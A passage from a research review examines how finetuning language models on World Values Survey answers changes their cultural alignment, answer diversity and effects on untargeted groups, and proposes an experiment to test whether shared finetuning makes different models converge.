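| Western judgements, in Japanese | 49.1% | 63.2% | 75.5% |
| Western judgements, in English | 53.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |

On the Japanese test, all three models did better after training on Japanese judgements in English than on Western judgements in Japanese, so the source of the judgements mattered more than the language. The margin was 19 points for CALM2 but less than one for Swallow. The comparison also favours the Japanese data because the test came from the same dataset and used the same style of sentence. The pattern did not hold on the Western test, where Swallow did best after training on Japanese judgements in Japanese.

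Jinnai also trained CALM2 on ordinary chatbot requests translated from English. A reward model trained on hardly any Japanese chose the better of two replies to each request. This raised accuracy on the Japanese moral test from 55.6% to 72.1%, almost three-quarters of the gain from training on the Japanese judgements. Much of the apparent moral learning may therefore be a better grasp of instructions. Yao and colleagues similarly warn that preference data in general may reflect how fluent or helpful a reply is, whatever values it expresses.

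### Turning norms into rewards

A reward can also target values directly. In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) selected 62 WVS questions whose most common answer differs between countries, and turned each country's answer into a statement of a norm. One Turkish norm is that work should always come first, even if it means less spare time. They grouped the questions into eight clusters, such as religion, gender roles and work.

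During training, Qwen2.5-3B writes several replies to a question, and the system finds the cluster closest to that question in meaning. GPT-4o-mini compares each reply with the country's norms in the cluster. A reply gets +1 if it supports at least one norm, −1 if it contradicts any, and 0 if it is evasive or irrelevant. The training algorithm, GRPO, then compares each reward, r(i), with the others in the group:

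A(i) = (r(i) − mean) / standard deviation

If four replies receive 1, 1, 0 and −1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83, so their values of A are 0.90, 0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. GRPO changes Qwen's weights, but not GPT-4o-mini's, to make the first two replies more likely and the other two less likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. An evasive reply gets a lower A than any reply in its group that supports a norm, which pushes Qwen to take a position.

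Zhao and colleagues compared CultureRL, which used only CultureLLM's questions (500 for each of nine countries), with supervised finetuning on both the questions and answers. The table shows the match with the WVS, measured as 100 × (1 − Jensen-Shannon divergence), and F1 scores on content moderation datasets like those in *From Surveys to Narratives*. "Low" and "high" refer to the resources available for a culture. Iraq and Bangladesh are among the low-resource cultures, and China and the United States are among the high-resource ones.

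| Method | WVS, low | WVS, high | Moderation, low | Moderation, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.7 | 73.1 | 40.4 | 41.8 |
| Supervised, one model per country | 75.9 | 75.8 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| CultureRL, one model per country | 81.4 | 78.0 | 47.1 | 49.4 |
| Supervised, joint model | 79.1 | 79.8 | 40.7 | 43.2 |
| CultureRL, joint model | 82.6 | 82.9 | 46.3 | 49.4 |

With separate models, CultureRL's lead on the survey was 5.5 points for low-resource cultures and 2.2 for the others. With a joint model, the leads were nearly equal, at 3.5 and 3.1. These results are weak evidence about what happens when finetuning data are scarce, because every country had the same 500 questions.

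The survey gains are also unsurprising, since the rewards came from the survey. Moderation is a better test of transfer. Supervised finetuning barely improved moderation, consistent with the survey-only results in *From Surveys to Narratives*, while CultureRL improved it by several points. But China accounts for half of the joint model's average lead over supervised finetuning, and the joint model did slightly worse than its supervised counterpart for Bangladesh, Germany and the United States.

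The researchers also give examples of the failure that critics of survey training predict. When asked whether work is the main part of life, the supervised Turkish model said that this varies from person to person, even though it had picked the majority's answer on the related survey questions. The CultureRL version described the Turkish emphasis on hard work. GPT-4o chose CultureRL's replies for most countries, but it judged them against the same kind of survey statements used for the rewards.

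Firmer answers aren't always better. Another question was whether someone who has cut off their family should still pay for a relative's care home or funeral. The Iraqi CultureRL model answered yes, because family is very important in Iraq. The supervised model mentioned the conflict and listed things to consider, which might be more useful to an Iraqi in that position. The norms are majority answers, so a reply that defends a large minority's view can score −1.

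The quality of the reward also depends on the judge. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human labels on 81% of 101 replies, all about Chinese norms. *CRISP* (2026) replaces the general-purpose judge with a reward model trained for cultural situations, and adds a second reward for replies that draw on the relevant norm.

The model that answers the user may not need finetuning. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) trains a separate model to write the norms that apply to a situation, then puts them in the prompt of an unchanged model. On SafeWorld, one of its benchmarks, this beat finetuning the answering model by 18.0 percentage points on coverage and 14.1 on faithfulness. A user or developer could also read the norms and correct a wrong one, which is much harder once training has built it into the weights.

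### What carries over to other tasks

The best evidence that finetuning changes more than survey answers comes from training on NormAd's stories and with CultureRL's rewards, but each result depends on one fairly small model (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B, respectively). Both studies also relied mainly on tests like CultureLLM's, on which a model can score higher just by giving more definite verdicts.

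Nobody has yet trained the same model separately on equal amounts of survey answers, stories, conversations and norm-based rewards, then tested all the versions the same way. CultureRL's supervised baseline was trained on survey answers, so stories might have done just as well as rewards. These comparisons also left out the strongest survey method, training on full distributions of answers. CLCA's maths control would be useful in all of them, because it shows how much of a gain comes from further training of any kind.

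Yao and colleagues' data could provide a better test than moderation, at least for four Asian countries. The same people filled in the questionnaires and responded to concrete situations, so researchers could train a model on the questionnaire answers and check it against the responses to the situations.

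## What finetuning does to groups it was not aimed at

Most finetuning studies test a model on the same cultures they trained it on, so they can easily miss harm to other groups. To look for such harm, Czolgowski and Iyasele trained two models on five personas each, then tested them on all 63 of their demographic personas from China, Slovakia and the United States.

### Three models before training

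The September 2026 study used Google's Gemma3-12B, the Polish model Bielik-11B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. Its only test question was how important God is in the respondent's life. The table gives the average normalised Wasserstein distance between the personas' answers and those of the matching survey respondents. A distance of 0 is a perfect match.

| Model | American personas | Slovak personas | Chinese personas |
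|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B (Poland) | 0.288 | 0.249 | 0.173 |
| Gemma3-12B (US) | 0.293 | 0.306 | 0.199 |
| Qwen3-4B (China) | 0.348 | 0.286 | 0.436 |

No model matched its home population best, even if Slovaks are counted as Bielik's home population. Qwen's match with Chinese respondents was the worst in the table, at about 3.9 points per answer.

Bielik and Gemma both did best on China, but this probably has more to do with how the Chinese answers are distributed than with knowledge of the country. Because 52% of Chinese respondents chose 1, a model that always answered 1 would be only (2.8 − 1)/9 = 0.20 from the Chinese population. Bielik's distance was 0.173, which is only slightly better. A model that always gave the same answer could get no closer than about 0.23 to the American population, since 39% of Americans chose 10 and the rest averaged less than 5.

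Czolgowski and Iyasele write that Gemma answered 7 for nearly every persona, whatever the country, but this doesn't fit the table. If it had done so for the Chinese personas, its distance would have been at least (7 − 2.8)/9 = 0.47, more than twice the published figure. Its answers for those personas must have been much lower.

### Training on the five worst personas

For Bielik and Qwen, the researchers picked the five personas with the largest distances, ranked by the lower end of each one's margin of error so that a few unusual respondents wouldn't put a small group on the list. Bielik's five were all American, and four were men. Qwen's were all Chinese men, three of them aged 65 or over. The researchers dropped Gemma because the software that ran it didn't give access to its weights.

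Each training example paired a persona and a survey question with the most common answer among matching respondents. The researchers left out every question about religion, so any improvement on the God question would have to come from what the model had learned about these people's views on topics such as politics and family. They trained Bielik on 1,180 examples and Qwen on 1,003, both with LoRA.

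All five of Bielik's target personas moved closer to the survey answers, by 16.8% on average. For American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, the distance fell from 0.365 to 0.289. Qwen's targets got worse by 13.9% on average, and four of the five clearly got worse. For its least educated men over 65, the distance rose from 0.583 to 0.723, or about 6.5 points out of a possible 9. With so few personas, Qwen's result wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, while Bielik's was.

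For the other 58 personas, the average distance rose by only 0.019 in Bielik and 0.012 in Qwen, and neither change was significant. The results varied widely by country.

| Model | Untargeted personas | Change in distance | Percentage change | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik | 23 Chinese | +0.077 | +50.2% | 3 | 20 |
| Bielik | 23 Slovak | −0.032 | −10.4% | 20 | 3 |
| Bielik | 12 American | +0.008 | +6.3% | 6 | 6 |
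| Qwen | 18 Chinese | +0.085 | +27.6% | 2 | 16 |
| Qwen | 23 Slovak | −0.001 | +1.6% | 9 | 10 |
| Qwen | 17 American | −0.047 | −13.5% | 15 | 1 |

Bielik's overall figure is small because the Slovak gains cancelled out much of the Chinese losses:

(23 × 0.077 − 23 × 0.032 + 12 × 0.008) / 58 ≈ 0.019

The significance test made the problem even harder to see. It compares the average change with how much the changes vary, and large changes in opposite directions increase that variation.

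Bielik's five worst personas were all American before training and all Chinese afterwards, and four of those Chinese personas were over 65. The worst was the least educated Chinese men over 65, whose distance rose by 251%, from about 0.125 to 0.439. That is larger than the distance for any of the American personas the training was meant to help.

Czolgowski and Iyasele say that finetuning "redistributes rather than removes bias", but this slightly understates the problem. When their figures for targeted and untargeted personas are combined, Bielik's average distance over all 63 rose from about 0.232 to 0.245, so finetuning also increased the total error. The three countries' averages became more equal, mainly because Bielik became less accurate for the country it had matched best.

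### Why the other groups' answers changed

The researchers' explanation for Bielik, that training pushed its answers upward for everyone, fits most of the results. Higher answers suit Slovaks, whose average of 6.4 is close to the Americans' 6.7, but move Chinese personas further from the Chinese average of 2.8. The explanation fits the twelve untargeted American personas less well, since half of them got worse.

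Czolgowski and Iyasele attribute the general shift to LoRA, which they think can't raise answers only for the personas that need it. The training data may be a better explanation, since LoRA's effect can differ from one prompt to another. Every example in Bielik's training described an American, so nothing in the data kept the model's Chinese answers from changing too.

Their account of Qwen is less convincing. They say an "attempted downward shift" toward secular answers helped the American personas but failed for the Chinese ones because earlier safety training resisted it. But a fall should have helped the Chinese personas, and their plot of one Chinese target persona shows Qwen's answers moving up. A general rise would explain both results more simply, because it would move the model further from Chinese respondents and closer to the many Americans who answer 10.

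If Qwen's answers did rise in general, training on American answers and training on Chinese answers had the same effect on the God question. The cause might be something the two training sets share, such as using the most common answer as the target, rather than either country's values. If the most common answers to many of the other questions happened to be high numbers, both models could have learned to favour high numbers. Luo and colleagues found that training on the most common answers made Llama 3.1 8B slightly worse at matching the survey even for its target groups. To test this explanation, researchers could train one copy of Qwen on the full distributions of Chinese answers and another on the same questions with the answers shuffled.

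It's also unclear why Bielik's targets improved and Qwen's didn't. Bielik has almost three times as many parameters, and Czolgowski and Iyasele cite several studies in which larger models used information about personas better. But Bielik also had more training examples and was post-trained differently, and its target personas started with distances of 0.32 to 0.37, compared with 0.53 to 0.64 for Qwen's. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate these causes with only one model of each kind.

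They also report that the damage in Bielik grew with cultural distance from the training targets, with a correlation of 0.57. But they measured distance between country averages, so the 58 personas share only three distance values, and the values for Slovakia and the United States are almost the same. The correlation therefore adds little beyond the contrast between Chinese personas and everyone else. All of these results come from one question and one prompt. The same training might do no harm on a question where Chinese and American answers are similar.

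### Better scores and less variety

Training on many countries at once should avoid a shift toward any one of them, but it can create a different problem. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) finetuned six models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, on the WVS answers of people from fourteen countries. For each country, it used the answers of 20 people for training and 80 others for testing, on 31 topics such as trust, immigration and elections.

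Each model has two scores, both from 0 to 100. Alignment is how similar a persona's answer is to that of the real person it describes. Diversity is how much the answers of personas from different countries differ. On a question with four ordered options, for example, answers one step apart have a similarity of 67 and a difference of 33. The real respondents have a diversity of 37.9.

Alignment rose in all six models, by up to 11.9 points. Diversity fell sharply in all of them.

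| Model | Diversity before | After training on 14 countries | After training without the US and Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

With a diversity of 0.5, Gemma gave almost the same answers whether it was playing a Nigerian or a New Zealander. People chose an average of 3.6 different options per question, while the finetuned models chose between 1.1 and 1.7.

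A model can raise its alignment this way because typical answers score well. Since people from different countries differ by 37.9 on average, a model that copied the answers of a random person from the wrong country would still have an alignment of about 62. The finetuned Mistral scored 69.9 in the version without the US and Australia. A model could plausibly reach that level by learning the most typical answer to each question and giving it to everyone, without learning anything about individual countries.

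The models didn't always choose the majority's answer, though. When asked how far they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of people chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the finetuned models always chose "do not trust very much". *Aligned but Flattened* suggests that this answer is a safe middle position, close to most people's views. That can't be the whole explanation, because when more than half of people choose one option, that option has the smallest average error.

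The paper also warns that finetuning marginalises minorities, citing the Nigerian group that the models matched worst, but its figures for this group are mixed. After training on all fourteen countries, three models matched the group better and three matched it worse, with the largest drop (27%) in Qwen2.5. After training without the US and Australia, all six matched it worse than before.

Part of the gap between the models and real people arises because the models were tested at temperature 0. At that setting, a model gives only its best guess for each persona, and best guesses vary less than people do, so even an ideal model wouldn't reach 37.9. This can't explain the fall in diversity, since the researchers tested the models the same way before training.

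In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) quantified this limit and also tested higher temperatures. Ziaei finetuned several models on 100,000 WVS answers from twelve countries, then tested them on six other questions. The personas were more detailed than usual and included each respondent's religion, level of trust and leanings on both axes of the cultural map. Ziaei measured variety by dividing the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of people's answers, so a ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's.

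The most useful results come from Tulu 3, a series of assistants built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, because Ziaei could follow one model from pretraining to survey finetuning. The table compares five Western countries with the other seven (Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria).

| Stage of training | Western countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.21 | 1.22 |
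| After instruction tuning | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After finetuning on the survey | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The base model's answers were more varied than people's and showed no gap between the two groups of countries. Most of the loss of variety and most of the gap appeared during ordinary instruction tuning, before the model had seen any survey data. Finetuning on the survey then raised accuracy from 49.7% to 57.9% and brought the model closer to people's distributions overall, but it reduced variety further. The variety ratio was 0.11 for Nigeria and 0.87 for Britain.

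Ziaei estimates that a perfect guesser with only these persona descriptions would have an average ratio of about 0.31. The finetuned model's overall ratio of 0.50 is above that level, so it is not in itself a failure. The ratios for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya were below it, so for these countries the model missed differences that the descriptions could have helped it predict.

Sampling answers at random didn't help. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7% of the finetuned model's answers and moved the overall ratio from 0.50 to 0.51, because the model now put nearly all the probability on a single answer. When asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, it answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents, including Kenyans, whose average was 3.4 out of 10. GPT-4o did the same without any survey finetuning, so ordinary safety training may be the cause. Developers would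 want a chatbot to give this answer for most purposes other than simulating a survey.

The training method makes some difference. Ziaei trained the Tulu model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), using pairs of answers from people with contrasting backgrounds. In a smaller Qwen model, DPO reduced the ratio by 0.11 and ordinary supervised finetuning by 0.05. Other researchers have found that DPO tends to make a model give the preferred answer every time, which would explain the difference. Training on full distributions can also reduce variety. After Cao and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned model this way, its answers differed less from country to country.

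### Subgroups in Singapore

People within one country can also gain unequally from finetuning. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, using the WVS answers of 2,012 Singaporeans to 214 questions. They trained seven open models on the most common answers of 50 subgroups, such as women, Malays or Buddhist men. They tested the models on 48 combinations of traits that weren't in the training data, such as Malays aged 55 to 64.

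Average accuracy on these new subgroups rose from 45.0% to 62.4%. Before training, even GPT-4.1 scored only 57.4%. Tan and colleagues conclude that the models learned to put a persona together from its parts. But the training and test sets contained the same 214 questions, so the models may instead have learned what Singaporeans in general think. On 49 of those questions, every subgroup had the same most common answer. A fairer baseline would be a model that always gives the national majority's answer.

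The gains carried over only slightly to free-form replies. Another model judged whether the finetuned models' replies or GPT-4.1's better reflected the subgroup's values, and the finetuned models won 32.2% of the time, up from 30.0%.

Tan and colleagues' main warning is that finetuning widened the disparity between subgroups, even though each had the same number of training examples. The disparity widened only in the average size of the models' errors, which takes into account how far a wrong answer is from the right one. The difference between the largest and smallest average error, divided by the largest, rose from 0.280 to 0.336. But the gap in accuracy between the best and worst subgroups shrank.

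A relative gap can widen while the absolute gap narrows. The table shows this for the age and ethnicity subgroups. Errors are fractions of the answer scale, averaged over the seven models.

| | Largest error | Smallest error | Difference | Difference as a share of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 0.313 | 0.232 | 0.081 | 26% |
| After finetuning | 0.215 | 0.145 | 0.070 | 33% |

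Malays aged 55 to 64 had the largest error of the thirteen subgroups, both before and after training. Their error fell by almost a third and their accuracy rose by 15.5 points, the smallest accuracy gain of any subgroup. All thirteen subgroups improved on both measures, so this uneven improvement is a much milder problem than Bielik's.

### Possible remedies

The results from Singapore suggest that the simplest remedy is to train on many groups at once. The best cross-country evidence for this is that Cao and colleagues' models also improved on countries missing from their training data. But neither study used personas or questions like those in the Bielik experiment, and nobody has repeated that experiment with Chinese and Slovak answers added to the training data. *Aligned but Flattened* and Ziaei's study also show that training on data from a dozen or more countries doesn't prevent a loss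 of variety.

Another option is to give more weight to whichever group the model currently serves worst. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, tested this with Gemma 2B, using opinion surveys from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Their method minimises the loss of the worst-off group:

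L = max(L₁, L₂, …, L₅)

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it faster when the group's loss is high, so the model learns more from that group's examples. Over five runs, this improved results for the worst-off group and reduced the differences between groups. But all five countries were in the training data. The method can't protect a group with no examples, such as the Chinese in Bielik's training.

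For such groups, Czolgowski and Iyasele propose adding a penalty to the training loss:

L = L_target + λ · W_others

L_target is the usual loss on the target personas, W_others is the distance between the other personas' answers and the survey, and λ sets how much weight the other personas get. Setting λ = 0 gives the training that Bielik had. Nobody has tested the penalty on this problem, and it needs survey data for every group it is meant to protect. A version that needs no survey data could penalise any change in the other personas' answers, but it would also preserve the model's existing mistakes about those groups. Tan and colleagues suggest penalising differences between subgroups, but they haven't tested this either.

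Another way to avoid the problem is to use separate adapters. If Bielik's American training were in its own LoRA adapter, a developer could switch it off for Chinese personas, and their answers would be the same as before that training. The system then needs a way to choose the right adapter. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the model predict which of five cultures a text comes from, and uses no adapter if none fits. The full system, which also generates training data for each task, did better than the alternatives on most tests of content moderation and cultural knowledge.

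It's less clear how much of this was due to training a separate adapter for each culture. When trained on plain WVS answers, separate adapters had higher average moderation scores than a joint adapter for four of the five cultures. When trained on CultureLLM's reworded questions, the joint adapter did better for three of the five. The study didn't test whether the adapters changed the models' answers to survey questions.

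Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CuMA*, did test this. Their model has eight adapters in each adapted layer, and a small network picks two based on the text and a description of the person. On a benchmark made from WVS questions, Llama 3.1 8B with these adapters predicted 50.5% of answers correctly, compared with 45.3% after full finetuning of a single set of weights. For Qwen3-8B, the distance from people's answer distributions was 0.19, compared with 0.28 when adapters were chosen from the text alone.

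Sun and colleagues argue that training a single set of weights on groups with opposing values produces a vague average of those values. In their tests, models trained this way spread their probability over more answers than CuMA did. This seems to contradict Ziaei's finding that a finetuned model put almost all its probability on one answer per question. The models and training methods differ, so both findings could be right. A model can also spread its probability over several answers for every persona and still have the same most likely answer for all of them, in which case it would look flattened at temperature 0.

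Some methods, such as Luo and colleagues' ACE-Align, train a model directly on the differences between groups. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) also does this, and its method beat earlier ones on five survey datasets and needed up to 69% less real data. This training should discourage a model from giving every group the same answer, but only for the groups whose differences it learns.

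Mixing in another model's answers can also restore variety after training. Ziaei replaced a random 5% of the finetuned Tulu model's answers with those of a small Qwen model that had no survey training. On held-out data, this raised the ratio from 0.51 to 0.62 and brought the answers slightly closer to people's distributions, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Nigeria's ratio rose from 0.13 to 0.36. Some of the added variety is probably error, since the Qwen model was right only 39% of the time.

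## Whether finetuning brings different models closer together

Finetuning different developers' models on the same survey answers could move each model closer to the people surveyed without making the models more alike. No study seems to have published the distances between different models' map positions before and after the same finetuning, so the evidence is indirect.

### Shared error and spread

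Some simple algebra separates the two aims. Suppose *n* models have map positions m₁ to mₙ, their average position is m̄, and the target population is at t. Then:

(1/n) · Σ |mᵢ − t|² = |m̄ − t|² + (1/n) · Σ |mᵢ − m̄|²

The left-hand side is the models' mean squared distance to the target. The term |m̄ − t|² is their shared error, which depends only on where their average lies. The last term is their spread, the mean squared distance from that average. The formula follows from writing each mᵢ − t as (mᵢ − m̄) + (m̄ − t) and squaring it. The extra term this produces, 2(mᵢ − m̄) · (m̄ − t), adds up to zero across the models because deviations from an average cancel.

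The table applies the formula to four of Nguyen and Ahmad's models and an invented target at (0, −1).

| Model | Position | Squared distance to target | Squared distance to the models' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | (3.66, 0.18) | 14.79 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | (1.28, 0.39) | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | (3.38, −0.60) | 11.58 | 0.19 |
| Mistral-7B | (3.66, −1.51) | 13.66 | 1.71 |
| Mean | (2.995, −0.385) | 10.90 | 1.55 |

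The shared error is 2.995² + 0.615² = 9.35, and 9.35 + 1.55 = 10.90. Training could reduce either part without the other.

| Effect of training | Shared error | Spread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.35 | 1.55 | 10.90 |
| All four move by (−2.995, −0.615) | 0 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| All four move to their average | 9.35 | 0 | 9.35 |
| Each moves halfway to the target | 2.34 | 0.39 | 2.72 |

(The last row is slightly off because of rounding.) Moving all four models by the same vector puts their average on the target but leaves the distance between GPT-4o and Claude unchanged at 2.4 units. Moving them all to their average makes them identical but does little for the target population. It would even raise Claude's squared distance to the target from 3.57 to 9.35, because Claude starts closest to the target and furthest from the other models.

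The spread matters more for some populations than for others. For the target at (0, −1), the shared error is 86% of the total, so most of the error would remain whichever of the four models people used. For a population at (3, 0), the shared error would be only 0.15, and nearly all of the total would come from differences between the models.

### Giving several models the same training

Zhang and colleagues finetuned six models on the same survey answers, after which each model's personas differed much less from one another. This doesn't necessarily bring different models closer together. If one model always answers 1 on a seven-point scale and another always answers 7, neither varies at all, but they are as far apart as the scale allows. On the question about trusting people of another nationality, the models did become more alike, with nearly all of them settling on the same answer. But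 on a question about attending religious services, finetuned models generally favoured the most common answer, chosen by 39% of people, while the version of Qwen3-4B trained without the US and Australia mostly chose an option that only 6% had picked.

Summary scores can't settle whether finetuning brings models closer together, because two models that are right equally often can still make different mistakes. Before training, the six models chose the most common human answer between 38.5% and 41.6% of the time. After training on all fourteen countries, the range widened to between 47.6% and 57.7%. In Ziaei's results, by contrast, the same kind of preference training narrowed the accuracy gap between Tulu 3 and the much smaller Qwen 3.5 9B from 11.3 points to 4.9.

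Two models can be no farther apart than the sum of their distances from the same population. Luo and colleagues' ACE-Align training reduced Llama 3.1 8B's average distance from survey respondents from about 0.19 to 0.14, and Qwen3-8B's from about 0.21 to 0.16. The two models could therefore have been at most 0.40 apart before training and 0.30 afterwards. The actual distance between them could have risen or fallen within those limits.

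In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) compare more directly how far the same finetuning moves different models. They finetuned two sizes of Llama 3 and two of Qwen3 on general chatbot data, then asked them 550 questions about topics such as immigration. GPT-4o classified each reply as supporting a position, opposing it or staying neutral. In both families, models trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, became more neutral, while those trained on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by an earlier OpenAI model, became more supportive. Some of the WildChat models' shared neutrality probably came from learning to decline to answer, because 62% of a sample of the dataset's neutral conversations were refusals.

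The researchers then trained the models with DPO on pairs of replies, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They marked the supporting reply as preferred in one version and the opposing reply in the other. The table shows how much the probability of the preferred stance rose in the two smaller models, both already trained on WildChat.

| Topic | Llama 3B, support | Qwen 4B, support | Llama 3B, oppose | Qwen 4B, oppose |
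|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Progressive economic policies | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Immigration | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Climate change action | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Death penalty | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Average of all eleven topics | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.23 |

Training toward support moved the two models by almost the same amount on average, much like the shared vector in the example. Training toward opposition moved Llama about twice as far as Qwen, and further on every topic. Unless Qwen started out much more opposed than Llama, this would have left the models further apart, even though both were trained on the same data.

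### When the starting point matters

The training method affects how much of its earlier values a model keeps. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, studied this with American opinion questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree. They trained base versions of Llama, Qwen and OLMo on eleven mixtures of the two groups' answers, ranging from all the second group's to all the first group's. A model's score is the share of its answers that match the first group, counting only answers that match either group.

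All three models exaggerated the mixture of views in their training examples when answering questions that the training covered. For example, if 70% of the examples took the Democratic side, more than 70% of a model's answers to those questions did. How much the models exaggerated depended more on the choice and order of training methods than on the choice of model. Exaggeration can make models agree more often. Two models that each gave the Democratic answer to a random 70% of questions would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of them, while two models that always gave it would agree on all of them.

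In another experiment, Liu and colleagues prepared eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B whose Democratic scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of supervised finetuning on a balanced mixture brought all the copies close to 0.5, while DPO on the same mixture left them near their original scores. DPO brought a strongly partisan copy back to 0.5 only when a clear majority of the examples came from the other side, and some training sequences that included reinforcement learning could not reach 0.5 with any mixture.

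This is the best evidence that shared finetuning can remove differences, but all eleven copies came from one model, and the researchers tested them on questions the training had covered. Two copies could also both score 0.5 and agree on very little, if one sided with Democrats on guns and Republicans on immigration and the other did the reverse.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that differences between model families remained after identical training in reward models, which developers usually build from an existing language model. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one built from Llama and the other from Gemma. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama-based model scored variations of "Freedom" highest, while the Gemma-based model scored "Love" highest.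 Across ten reward models and 27 positive prompts of this kind, those built from Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and words about relationships lower, than those built from Gemma did. The pattern reversed on 27 negative prompts, such as ones asking for the worst thing ever.

The researchers traced the difference back to the pretrained models and found that it persisted when they trained their own reward models from both families with the same data and settings. In a comparison of the underlying chatbots, the gap between "Love" and "Freedom" generally grew with model size, so larger models may not converge by themselves. However, the difference is one of degree, since even the Llama reward models had more words about relationships than about achievement among their ten highest-scoring words.

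These results are compatible if shared training mainly changes models' values on the topics its examples cover. Liu and colleagues trained models directly on the opinions they later tested. Ordinary preference data seldom pits one value against another, and Bhatia and colleagues found that two popular datasets of such data barely changed the values their models had learned earlier. By the same reasoning, finetuning on survey answers about religion could bring models closer together on religion but not on trust.

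Experiments on personality, rather than cultural values, show that one method can work across model families. LoRA adapters for traits such as extraversion shifted the measured traits of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. But an adapter that makes every model more extraverted may leave the differences between them intact. *Open Character Training* (2025) also compares Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B before and after character training, but charts each model's changes in preferred traits separately. In cultural finetuning, Bielik improved and Qwen declined, but this provides little evidence about convergence because the two models were finetuned on different countries' answers.

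Models can also become alike through distillation, in which one model is trained on another's output. Liu and colleagues trained small Qwen, Llama and OLMo models on the output of their opinionated Llama models. The small models acquired the opinionated models' preferences even when the training text contained no explicit opinion questions. This makes distillation a more plausible explanation for similarities between companies' models, though it doesn't show that any particular company's model acquired its values this way.

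### An experiment that could answer the question

An adequate experiment could use six models, a small and a large one from each of three families. They should have open weights, because companies can change the models behind an API without notice. The researchers would train three copies of each model: one on survey answers, one on the same questions with the answers shuffled, and one on neutral text of the same length. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) is a good example of such control because its two models differ only in the written principles used to train them. They share the same pretraining data, human feedback, number of training steps and random seeds.

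The neutral copies are needed because any finetuning might bring models together. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) compared the meaning of models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts at each stage of post-training, and found strong convergence as soon as the models had learned to follow instructions. Neutral training can also have side effects. In the personality experiments, a control adapter meant to leave every trait unchanged made Llama apologise for mistakes it hadn't made almost as often as the agreeableness adapter did. The shuffled answers help separate the effect of learning the survey's format from the effect of learning its content.

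Repeating each training run with three random seeds would require 6 × 3 × 3 = 54 runs. If each run took fifteen minutes, as Czolgowski and Iyasele's did, all of them would take less than fourteen hours on one graphics processor, although larger models or datasets would take longer. All the models should be trained on the same data, but the same settings may suit one model family and harm another. The researchers could therefore also tune the settings for each model on a separate set of questions, and report results with both the shared and the tuned settings.

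The training data should not include any of the test questions. If the researchers test the ten map questions, they also need to remove close paraphrases of them. Nguyen and Ahmad's thirty prompts and ten seeds would be a reasonable minimum for each question. The models should answer both as the default persona and as people from several countries, including some that the training left out. Testing the models on requests for advice would show whether any convergence extends beyond questionnaires.

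The main result would be the change in spread, S, compared with the control:

E = (S_after − S_before for survey training) − (S_after − S_before for neutral training)

Suppose the spread starts at 1.55 and falls to 0.60 after survey training, but only to 0.90 after neutral training. Then E = −0.95 − (−0.65) = −0.30, so the survey answers account for less than a third of the 0.95 reduction.

The analysis should also correct for measurement noise, which makes models look further apart than they are. If each position has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each axis, four models with the same true position would have an apparent spread of about ¾ × (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.375. The statistical test should account for overlap between pairs, because six models form fifteen pairs and each model appears in five of them. One unusual model could therefore make many pairs look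 as if they had converged.

Finally, the experiment must measure the distance between each model's country personas. If every model learned to answer 5 to every question, the spread between models would fall to zero, but all the country personas would also become the same. A smaller distance between models is evidence of better cultural knowledge only if each model's Jordanian and Swedish personas stay about as far apart as Jordanians and Swedes are.

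### Whether models should agree

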